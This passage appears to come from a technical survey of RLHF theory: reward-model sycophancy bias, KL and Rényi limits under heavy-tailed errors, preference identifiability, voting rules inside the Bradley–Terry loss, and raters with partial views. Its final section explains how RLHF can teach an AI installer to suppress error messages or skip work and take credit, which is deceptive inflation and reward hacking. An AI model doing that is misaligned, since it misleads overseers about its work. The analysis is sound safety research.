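The same bias affects best-of-n sampling differently, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. For a given output, let U be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher. The output is selected if the other n − 1 draws all score below it, so selection multiplies its probability by n × U^(n−1). A trait becomes more common when it is positively correlated with this weight.

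In the 62% case, every agreeing answer scores 0.49 above every correction. Best-of-n returns a correction only if all n draws are corrections, so agreement rises from 40% to 64% with two draws and 87% with four. KL-penalised training at λ = 1 raised agreement only to 52%, because the small score gap limited the shift. In practice, scores vary within each group, so best-of-n raises agreement less than this.

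Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One question was whether muscle can turn into fat, and the user guessed yes. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

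They then ran best-of-n with a separate policy. Drawing more samples increased agreement on prompts where the reward model had favoured it and reduced agreement on the others. A version of the policy trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original. The direction of the change therefore matched the theory. The 30 to 40% figure is less certain because the two instructions also produced different styles of answer, and the reward models may have been responding to a warm or confident tone. The team did not control for length or sentiment.

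### A penalty that cancels the lean

Suppose a developer wants everything else that training teaches but no increase in agreement with false beliefs. Among all policies that meet this condition, Shapira and colleagues find the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. Training reaches it if the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false belief:

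penalty = max(0, (1/λ) × ln(m₁/m₀))

In the 62% case the penalty is 0.49 at every λ, which exactly cancels the raters' bias and returns agreement to 40%. When scores vary within the groups, the right penalty depends on λ. In the example with rare high-scoring flattery, it is zero at λ = 0.5 and 0.86 at λ = 2. The penalty moves probability between the two groups but does not change the relative odds of answers within each group, so the policy keeps what it learned about qualities such as clear writing.

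The condition only rules out an increase in sycophancy, so the starting policy's sycophancy remains. The method also needs a detector that can recognize agreement, including agreement by selective framing, and can identify during training which user beliefs are false. This detector is another proxy that the policy can learn to exploit. Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty is the smallest sufficient correction but do not train a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

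### When a KL limit fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study reward models that occasionally make enormous errors, rather than the modest ones considered so far. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and show that a KL limit's usefulness depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−ct). If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, then for any KL limit above zero and any target, some policy stays within the limit and has a proxy reward above the target. If true value is light-tailed, any gain in true value that such a policy makes over the starting policy vanishes as the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

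A KL limit restricts only the average change, so a policy can behave normally almost always and very occasionally produce an output with a huge mistaken score. The table compares two ways to add about 10 points of average reward like this. The chance of a score above t is exp(−t) in the light-tailed case and exp(−√t) in the heavy-tailed case.

| Mistaken score | How often the policy uses it | KL cost, light tail | KL cost, heavy tail | Order-2 Rényi cost, heavy tail |
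|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9.9 nats | 0.26 nats | 22 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 nats | 0.01 nats | 977 nats |

With a light tail, rarer and larger errors are no cheaper to exploit. With a heavy tail they get cheaper without end.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true value are light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. This is because a very high score is then likely to reflect real quality as well as error. Without independence, the result can fail even if errors average zero at every level of quality. For example, if only mediocre answers have large errors, they get all the top scores. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between error and true value explains why experiments find overoptimisation even though the reward models they examined look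 light-tailed.

Their evidence on that last point was that 16,000 outputs from a Llama model had roughly normally distributed scores under the reward model Starling 7B. They also searched for token sequences with extremely high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse ones.

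Training might not find the disastrous policy even where one exists. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that if the reward is wrong only on sufficiently improbable outputs, a limited amount of policy-gradient training ends up close to where it would have with the true reward. Each output influences policy-gradient training in proportion to how often the policy produces it, so outputs the policy almost never produces have little effect. The proof uses a simplified policy and rewards between −1 and 1, which excludes the enormous errors in the table, and it requires the probability of the wrongly rewarded outputs to be exponentially smaller the longer training runs.

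Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) remove the loophole in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* by limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL. Rényi divergence penalises large increases in any output's probability much more severely. The last column of the table shows that, at order 2, rarer exploits incur a larger penalty. They prove that a Rényi limit keeps the average proxy reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails. Best-of-n is also fairly safe in this respect because it can never make an output more than n times as likely, and the quantiliser's cap works the same way.

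Zhang and colleagues made rewards heavy-tailed by raising scores to powers such as 8, then checked the trained policy with a stronger reward model. Higher-order Rényi limits kept the two sets of scores more consistent with each other than a KL limit did. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary reward models have such heavy tails. Keeping the proxy reward finite also doesn't guarantee a good policy, and a Rényi limit would not specifically correct the 0.49-point lean towards agreement.

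### Why low average error is not enough

Developers commonly judge a reward model by its average accuracy on examples like those it trained on. To see what this guarantees, suppose its scores are off by an average of e on the starting policy's outputs, and that optimisation makes no output more than C times as likely. Each error then counts at most C times as much as before, so:

average error on the new policy's outputs ≤ C × e

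An average error of 0.01 points is harmless if C is 10, but if C is 1,000, the new policy's outputs could be overrated by 10 points on average. Best-of-n has C = n, but KL-penalised training has no built-in cap on C, so low average error alone is weak evidence about the policy it will produce.

A better way of using the same reward model can't fully solve this. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower bound on the loss of any procedure that chooses outputs using a reward model of a given accuracy. This minimum loss depends on coverage, meaning how often the starting policy already produces the outputs that a good policy would. Some such bound must hold because a reward model can have low average error and still be badly wrong about rare outputs. For example, a rare kind of output might be either excellent or worthless, and the reward model might give it a middling score in both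 cases. A procedure that uses the output does badly if it is worthless, and one that avoids it misses out if it is excellent.

Accuracy is also an incomplete guide because it doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves, for a simple policy that stores a separate probability for each output, that training with a more accurate reward model can be much slower than training with a less accurate one. If the reward model ranks outputs correctly but scores them almost equally, the policy gets very little signal about which outputs to make more likely. Random label flips tend to have this effect because they shrink the gaps between scores before they change the ranking.

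Some reward model errors can help training. Shang and colleagues show that a policy can stall for a long time on mediocre outputs that it already produces often, so a reward model that wrongly gives those a low score can speed up progress towards the best ones. They designed accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they do. These usually predicted a trained model's quality better than plain accuracy, though the correlation was still weak in some cases.

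One remedy is to make the reward model err towards underrating outputs, because optimisation favours overrated outputs over underrated ones. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on such a model needed no KL limit, whereas one trained on an ordinary reward model without the limit did much worse. Another remedy is to steer training towards policies for which the reward model is more reliable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does this by favouring policies around which the reward changes gradually, and reports better results than with a KL penalty. Both remedies suit errors that a reward model makes when it extrapolates. When 62% of raters favour a wrong answer, a reward model that reflects this preference is predicting its raters accurately, and neither method has an obvious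 way to detect the error.

### Why behaviour cannot separate bias from value

Calling that 62% a bias assumes that the raters don't really want agreement. Shapira and colleagues can call it one because they know which answers are false and have decided that accuracy matters more. The same labels could come from raters who value accuracy but have a weakness for agreeable answers, or from raters who value agreement and sometimes mistakenly choose the accurate answer.

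*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation places no constraint on what they want. The paper models a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function representing what the person wants and p is a planner, which turns R into behaviour and includes every bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner always connects the two, such as one that ignores R and always produces that behaviour.

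Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three useless explanations come out about as simple as any:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
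- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and fails perfectly.

A more troubling problem is that any sensible explanation (p, R) has a counterpart in which the person wants the opposite of R and a reversed planner pursues the opposite of what they want. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is identical, and the counterpart's program is only a few instructions longer. An AI that adopted the counterpart would work against everything the person cares about.

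A possible objection is that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and by similar reasoning simplicity can't single out the right split, yet physics works well. But a physicist who only needs predictions can use an odd split, whereas an AI that acts on people's values needs the right R. The objection is strongest against a separate step in the argument, the claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal reasons for this claim and label it a conjecture, and the reversed twin doesn't depend on it.

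People often agree when they judge each other's wants and weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, and that an AI would need some of these built in. Later work has mostly studied which assumptions are enough. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to choose well. If the observer assumes only that the person's choices become close to optimal over time, it can recover the favourite action in each situation but learn nothing general about the rest. If it assumes that the chance of each choice rises exponentially with its value, as in the Bradley–Terry model for pairs, it can bound the error in the whole reward function.

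Economists face the same difficulty, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. We can't infer a person's rewards, beliefs and patience together from their choices alone, but if we know the reward, as when a player wants to win a game, we can infer much more about the player's beliefs. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes the related approach of learning how people behave in tasks where their rewards are known, then applying that model to other tasks. This approach assumes that people have the same weaknesses in both settings, rather than that they are nearly rational.

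An observer can sometimes learn things by intervening that they couldn't learn by watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, like slot machines, and learns from the results. Suppose the user mistakes a fifth of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time then seems to succeed 60% of the time, and the user behaves exactly like someone who sees results correctly and whose option really does succeed 60% of the time. The paper proves that an observer who sees only the choices can't tell these two users apart better than by guessing, however long they watch.

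Confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, can be easier to detect. If the observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a strongly biased user keeps choosing it. The theorem assumes that the user is already very confident in the option, and that the observer can control the results and has only two possible models of the user to choose between. It is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the two models supply assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour.

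## Mathematical results on raters who disagree

A reward model gives each output a single score, so fitting one to raters who want different things requires a rule for combining their preferences. Developers rarely choose this rule. It follows from the loss function and matches the Borda count, a voting method that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century.

### The voting rule inside the loss

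Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. (Raters who lack information themselves are a separate problem.) The rater's identity is one example, and the rater's instructions can be another. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half, but a reward model trained on both halves has no input that shows which criterion the rater used.

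Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters disagree, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average chance of winning a comparison against the alternatives. They assume unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give any output any score.

A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives a short proof. At the lowest loss, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference. With the logistic loss, this requires that for every output y:

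average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side is the model's predicted average win rate for y, which rises with y's score, so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The model must match each output's average win rate, but it can still mispredict individual pairs.

### A minority with more at stake

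Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns from their labels to leave the grants out. This saves the majority a little time but deprives the others of information they badly need.

Suppose 60% of raters gain 1 from answer A compared with answer B, and 40% lose 10. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, 60% of the labels favour A, so the reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. But switching from B to A lowers average welfare by 3.4 (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4). At λ = 5, a policy that initially gave each answer half the time would end up giving A 88% of the time.

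The labels record which answer each person prefers but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average welfare from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show that the Borda ranking matches the welfare ranking when raters' departures from the average are independent noise with the same distribution for every output, as when everyone is slightly erratic.

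Less careful raters would help here. People make more mistakes when they care less, so their mistakes carry some information about how strongly they feel. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a choice sharpness of β = 1, those who gain 1 choose A only 73% of the time, while those who lose 10 almost never choose it. A then gets 44% of the labels and loses. With more careful raters (β = 3), A gets 57% and wins.

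Goals other than average welfare are also defensible, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### An irrelevant answer can change the winner

Now suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
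| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B, but B has the higher Borda count because it always beats C. The fitted model scores B about 0.3 above A and predicts that only 42% of raters prefer A to B. Without C in the data, the model scores A 0.41 above B, although no rater has changed their mind about A or B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same example, with five people choosing a favourite colour, and calls the result counterintuitive.

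B is a defensible choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda rewards broad acceptability, and critics object that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. The bigger problem is that the result depends on how often C appears. If A and B are equally common among the candidate answers, B wins when C makes up more than a fifth of them, and A wins otherwise.

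Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so these proportions can depend on which answers happened to be sampled. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. This prevents near-duplicates from changing the scores much, but somebody has to decide which answers count as close.

A real reward model also can't score every output independently, because the same network parameters determine all the scores. Halpern and colleagues report that, as a result, the fitted model can rank answer B above answer A even when every rater prefers A.

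### One label per pair

A Condorcet winner, such as A in the table, is an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF finds such winners more reliably than the Borda result suggests, because usually at most one rater labels each pair. Every recorded win rate is then 0% or 100%. They prove that if one answer beats all the others in these records, the reward model scores it highest.

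But the theorem applies to the recorded labels, which may not match the population's preferences. If a different randomly chosen rater labels each of the three pairs in the example, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its own 40% of the time. The other 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle. A network that generalises across similar prompts also, in effect, pools many raters' votes, which brings back the Borda averaging.

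When a pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing them with the majority's choice before fitting the model. The model then ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win, which puts A first. But a 51–49 split then counts the same as a 99–1 split, so the method discards the little information the labels contain about how strongly raters feel. In the first example, it would make the harmful answer look like the unanimous choice.

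Some populations of raters have no Condorcet winner. If a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, a third B > C > A and a third C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows. That result must depend on how raters' opinions vary, since raters who all agree never produce a cycle.

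Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by not using scores. It looks for a policy whose outputs raters prefer, on average, at least half the time over those of any other policy within the KL limit. Without a KL limit, that policy always gives A in the table's example and gives each answer in the cycle a third of the time.

### How much average welfare can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare methods by their distortion. A method's distortion is the best average welfare any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average welfare of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half the average welfare that was possible.

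They assume that every user values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the same β for everyone. They consider one prompt at a time and let the number of comparisons grow without limit. In their main model, the two answers in each pair are independent draws from a fixed source, which need not resemble the starting policy. The bounds depend on the quantity:

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

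If users pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and D is about 2.3.

| Method | Distortion | At β ≈ 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least D | At least 2.3 |
| Nash learning, with or without a KL limit | D | 2.3 |
| RLHF without a KL limit | At most D², and at least about β when β is large | At most 5.5 |
| RLHF with a KL limit | Can grow exponentially with β | – |

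The first row holds because comparisons understate strong preferences. Suppose 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At β ≈ 4.6, every comparison comes out about 50–50, so no method can identify the special answer, even though its average value is 0.19 and that of each other answer is 0.08.

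RLHF's exponential losses have a different cause. Suppose 5% of users value answer Y at 1 and answers X and Z at 0, while the other 95% value Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0. In direct comparisons, X beats Y 68% of the time, but Y beats Z 5.9% of the time and X beats Z only 4.8% of the time. If Z is 50 times as common in the comparison data as X or Y, the comparisons with Z dominate the fit, and the reward model scores Y above X.

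This does no harm if the policy can switch to Z, which has the highest score and is also the best answer. But if the starting policy almost never produces Z, a KL limit can prevent the policy from switching to it. Training then moves the policy towards Y, worth 0.05 on average, and away from X, worth 0.19. A similar construction with larger β makes the loss far worse, and at β = 10 the loss can exceed a factor of 100.

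*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a reply that shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the original paper, traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting policy. For RLHF with clipped rewards, in a regime the paper calls representative, distortion grows roughly as β × B. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the starting policy. If the starting policy in the example gave Z once in 10,000 tries, B would be at least 9. If the comparisons come from the starting policy itself, distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

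So the disagreement is mostly about how developers collect comparisons. In the standard recipe, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, both answers in a pair come from the starting policy. This is the favourable case. A developer who reuses comparisons between other models' answers may be in the unfavourable case.

Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the selection of one answer for a comparison pair can depend on the other answer. They are concerned that this applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

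Even in the favourable case, a user population can lose more than half its possible welfare under the best method when β ≈ 4.6, and D keeps growing as raters become more consistent.

### Raters who misreport

The examples so far assume honest labels, but under Borda count raters can sometimes get the result they want by labelling dishonestly. In the three-answer example, the 60% who rank the answers A, B, C want A to win. If some of them claim to prefer C to B, they lower B's Borda count without changing A's. A overtakes B once just over a fifth of all raters do this.

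*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic rater can move the policy arbitrarily far from what is best for the group. Existing methods are vulnerable, including some designed for diverse raters. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. The paper also proves that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy.

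One way to limit manipulation is to fit a separate reward estimate for each rater and take the median, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. Suppose five raters' estimates of a feature's importance are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last rater exaggerates and reports 100, the mean jumps from 3 to 22, but the median stays at 3. The method is approximately strategyproof, meaning that raters gain little by misreporting, if the labels cover the possible outputs well enough. It approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and labels increase.

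A median gives no extra weight to strong feelings, even when they are sincere rather than exaggerated. If 60% of raters gain 1 from an answer and 40% lose 10, the median is a gain of 1, so the harmful answer is chosen again.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies the later step of combining people's reported preferences. Letting a randomly chosen person decide is strategyproof, and so is holding a separate vote on each decision. The paper also shows how to maximise average welfare while capping the harm to any person or group. That would protect the 40%, but it requires knowing how much each person stands to lose, which people can exaggerate.

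### Scores that show disagreement

A reward model can show disagreement by predicting a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two versions of this method, which they call distributional preference learning. One predicts a mean and a variance, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the output.

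A test of this on HH-RLHF left out which question each rater had answered. The test measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the outputs explain. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, a sign that information was missing.

The combined data also left an opening for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. Many harmful answers are helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked. Siththaranjan and colleagues counted how often each reward model scored a jailbroken answer above a safe one:

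| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Prefers the jailbroken answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, using the average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, using the bottom 1% of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The table shows the version with a fixed set of scores. Predicting a range didn't help by itself. The improvement came from judging each answer by its pessimistic score, which penalises answers that do badly by either standard. That caution seems right for harmful requests, but it would still give the Pell Grant information a low score, because most users find it slightly annoying, however much it helps the rest. The method also can't infer how much each side cares from a 60–40 split alone.

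Asking each rater more questions can recover some of the missing information. For example, repeating a question can show whether a 73–27 split comes from raters who find the choice close or from two groups with firm preferences. If raters don't remember their earlier choice, those with firm preferences will repeat it every time, while raters who each choose the first answer 73% of the time will repeat their choice only 61% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per rater are enough to determine the mix of preferences in the population. They add that the time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

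### Different answers for different people

If one group values only answer A and an equally large group values only answer B, a policy that treats everyone alike can satisfy only half of them on average, while a policy whose answers depend on who is asking can satisfy them all. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method for learning such a policy from one comparison per user. With enough data, the policy's distortion is at most D within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

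In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

The developer has to list the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, both in training and in use. A group that isn't on the list gets no guarantee of its own, and neither does a minority within a listed group. The amount of data needed is inversely proportional to a group's size, so a group with 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons overall as one with 10%. Adding more groups of the same size requires few extra comparisons.

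Personalised methods fit a separate reward model for each user. Few people supply enough labels to train one from scratch, so these methods usually learn a few reward components from everyone's labels, then estimate each user's mix of components from a handful of their choices. An assistant could then mention Pell Grants to a low-income student without mentioning them to everyone else. But personalisation offers little help when one decision affects many people, such as how to allocate donated kidneys.

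Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation could also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. A score fitted to one person's choices reflects that person's weaknesses as well as their values. A personalised reward model can learn which users are easiest to flatter, whereas a pooled one that favours flattery does so for everyone.

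## Mathematical results on raters who see only part of what happened

The raters in the previous section disagreed about what was good, but they all knew what they were comparing. In practice, someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up has rarely seen the web pages the chatbot read, and someone checking a software agent's work may read only its log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what RLHF learns from such raters.

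### Learning how good things look

In their model, the policy sees everything, but the rater sees only observations, such as lines in a log. The rater considers what might have produced those observations and gives each explanation a probability. The apparent value of what happened is then an average over the explanations:

apparent value = sum of (rater's probability for an explanation × true value if it is correct)

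The rater is assumed to compare two logs by the Bradley–Terry formula, using the logs' apparent values in place of their true ones. This is generous, because it gives the rater consistent beliefs and correct standards. Lang and colleagues expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as this idealized rater does.

Ordinary RLHF does not account for the rater's limited view. If the same events always produce the same observations, then with unlimited labels RLHF learns the apparent value of everything the policy might do, up to a constant. Training then finds the policy that looks best to the rater. The robot hand that seemed to grasp an object is a simple case, because hovering in front of the object looked the same as grasping it and so earned the same score. The result also covers direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

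### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can be wrong in two directions, which Lang and colleagues measure separately:

overestimation error = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation error = max(0, true value − apparent value)

A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of these errors over everything it does. Relative to a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the rater and has a higher overestimation error. It shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error but is truly worse, so it has given up real performance to correct the rater's impression. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything. The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to discuss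 what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour on last week. This teaches the advisor more about the work but makes worse use of the meeting.

The main theorem is that if the best-looking policy isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

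apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

The best-looking policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so raters must overestimate the best-looking policy more or underestimate it less. More overestimation together with a higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true value is overjustification.

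The theorem allows the chosen policy to be better than it looks. Suppose option A is worth 10 but looks identical to B, which is worth −100. Option C is worth 5 and looks identical to D, which is worth 4. A rater who considers the two options in each pair equally likely values A at −45 and C at 4.5. Suppose also that trying for D sometimes produces B by accident. The policy then chooses C, which is better than the rater thinks but worth only half as much as A. This is overjustification by the paper's definition, because the policy gives up five points to avoid looking like B.

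### An installer that hides its errors

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an AI that installs software. It can install graphics drivers, which are worth 1 to the user, and then either stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. A working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The AI can also run the CUDA installation with a standard command-line option that discards error messages. A failure hidden this way subtracts 6, because the user dislikes hidden failures slightly more than visible ones.

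The rater sees only the log. If it reports the drivers and then nothing more, either the AI stopped there or a CUDA installation failed and the AI hid the error. The rater's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the values are:

| What the AI does | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
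| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, RLHF teaches the AI to hide its errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overrates that policy by 1.5 points on average and doesn't overrate the honest one. At 90% suspicion, RLHF selects the honest policy.

The rater stops preferring a silent log to a visible failure only when they think the log is more than 83% likely to conceal a failure. A visible failure leaves the user with −4, counting the drivers. A silent log is worth 1 if the AI stopped and −5 if it hid a failure, so a rater who assigns probability p to a hidden failure values the log at 1 − 6p. This falls below −4 only when p exceeds 5/6. A rater who thinks a silent log probably conceals a failure can therefore still reward hiding, because a possible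 failure looks better than a certain one. More generally, if hiding a failure lowers the user's payoff by an extra r points, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), which is 50% when r = 5.

Making the rater more suspicious doesn't help when CUDA is unlikely to install. If installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best policy is to install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, while trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5. But stopping always produces the ambiguous log. An AI that tries CUDA and hides any error produces the same log when it fails and a visible success when it succeeds, so it looks better to the rater than one that stops, whatever the level of suspicion. RLHF therefore never trains the AI to stop. At 50% suspicion it trains the AI to hide errors, and at 90% it trains the AI to try CUDA openly. The open attempt is overjustification, because the AI tries an installation that will probably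 fail in order to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

### Paying to reassure the rater

In the opposite case, the AI installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the installer logs only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. The AI can turn on verbose logging, which confirms that NumPy is installed but fills the log with text the user would rather not read. A log with no message now means that the AI either installed NumPy successfully or never tried, and the rater's trust is the probability they assign to success.

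Counting from the value of Python alone, the paper's formulas correspond to 5 points for a quiet success, 4 for a verbose one and −1 for a failure. If NumPy installs successfully half the time, the values are:

| What the AI does | True value | Apparent value at 90% trust | Apparent value at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries NumPy with default logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
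| Tries NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When the rater is trusting, the AI learns to skip the job and take credit for it. Stopping produces the same silent log as a quiet success without any risk of a visible error, so it always looks better to the rater than a quiet attempt. When trust falls below 30%, the AI instead learns to produce needless text, which loses half a point on average. The AI doesn't learn the best policy on either side of this threshold.

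Lang and colleagues checked both examples by training reward models on a simulated rater's choices. They varied the rater's beliefs and how much the rater disliked hidden errors or verbose logs. The learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts in the CUDA example, and did so in all but four cases in the NumPy example. These experiments test the algebra in tiny environments, so they don't show how often a real system would face such choices.

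Another small example in the paper shows that even a wiser rater cannot always choose labels that compensate for the missing information. Suppose outcome C is best but looks identical to B, and trying for C occasionally produces A, which looks different. Whatever rule the rater follows, B and C get the same score. The policy therefore never has a reason to prefer C, since it goes for B if that score is higher than A's, to avoid the risk of A, and goes for A if it is lower.

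The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is disappears if the rater knows exactly which policy produced the log and reasons perfectly about it. Such a rater could calculate the policy's average value without reading the log. During training the policy keeps changing, so raters are unlikely to know it that well.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

A developer who knows what raters believe could use their labels as evidence about their values, as Steiner suggests. Lang and colleagues call this making RLHF aware of partial observability. They ask how much of a rater's values this method could recover with unlimited labels and exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs.

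Sometimes it recovers everything. In the NumPy example, a silent log mixes two histories, stopping after Python and a quiet success. But we can work out the value of stopping from logs that aren't ambiguous:

Python only = nothing installed + (Python, then NumPy fails) − (NumPy fails without Python)

Once the developer knows that value, they can subtract its share from the apparent value of the silent log, and the remainder must come from quiet success. At 10% trust, the silent log looks 0.5 points better than Python alone, so the true value of a quiet success is 0.5 divided by 0.1, or 5.

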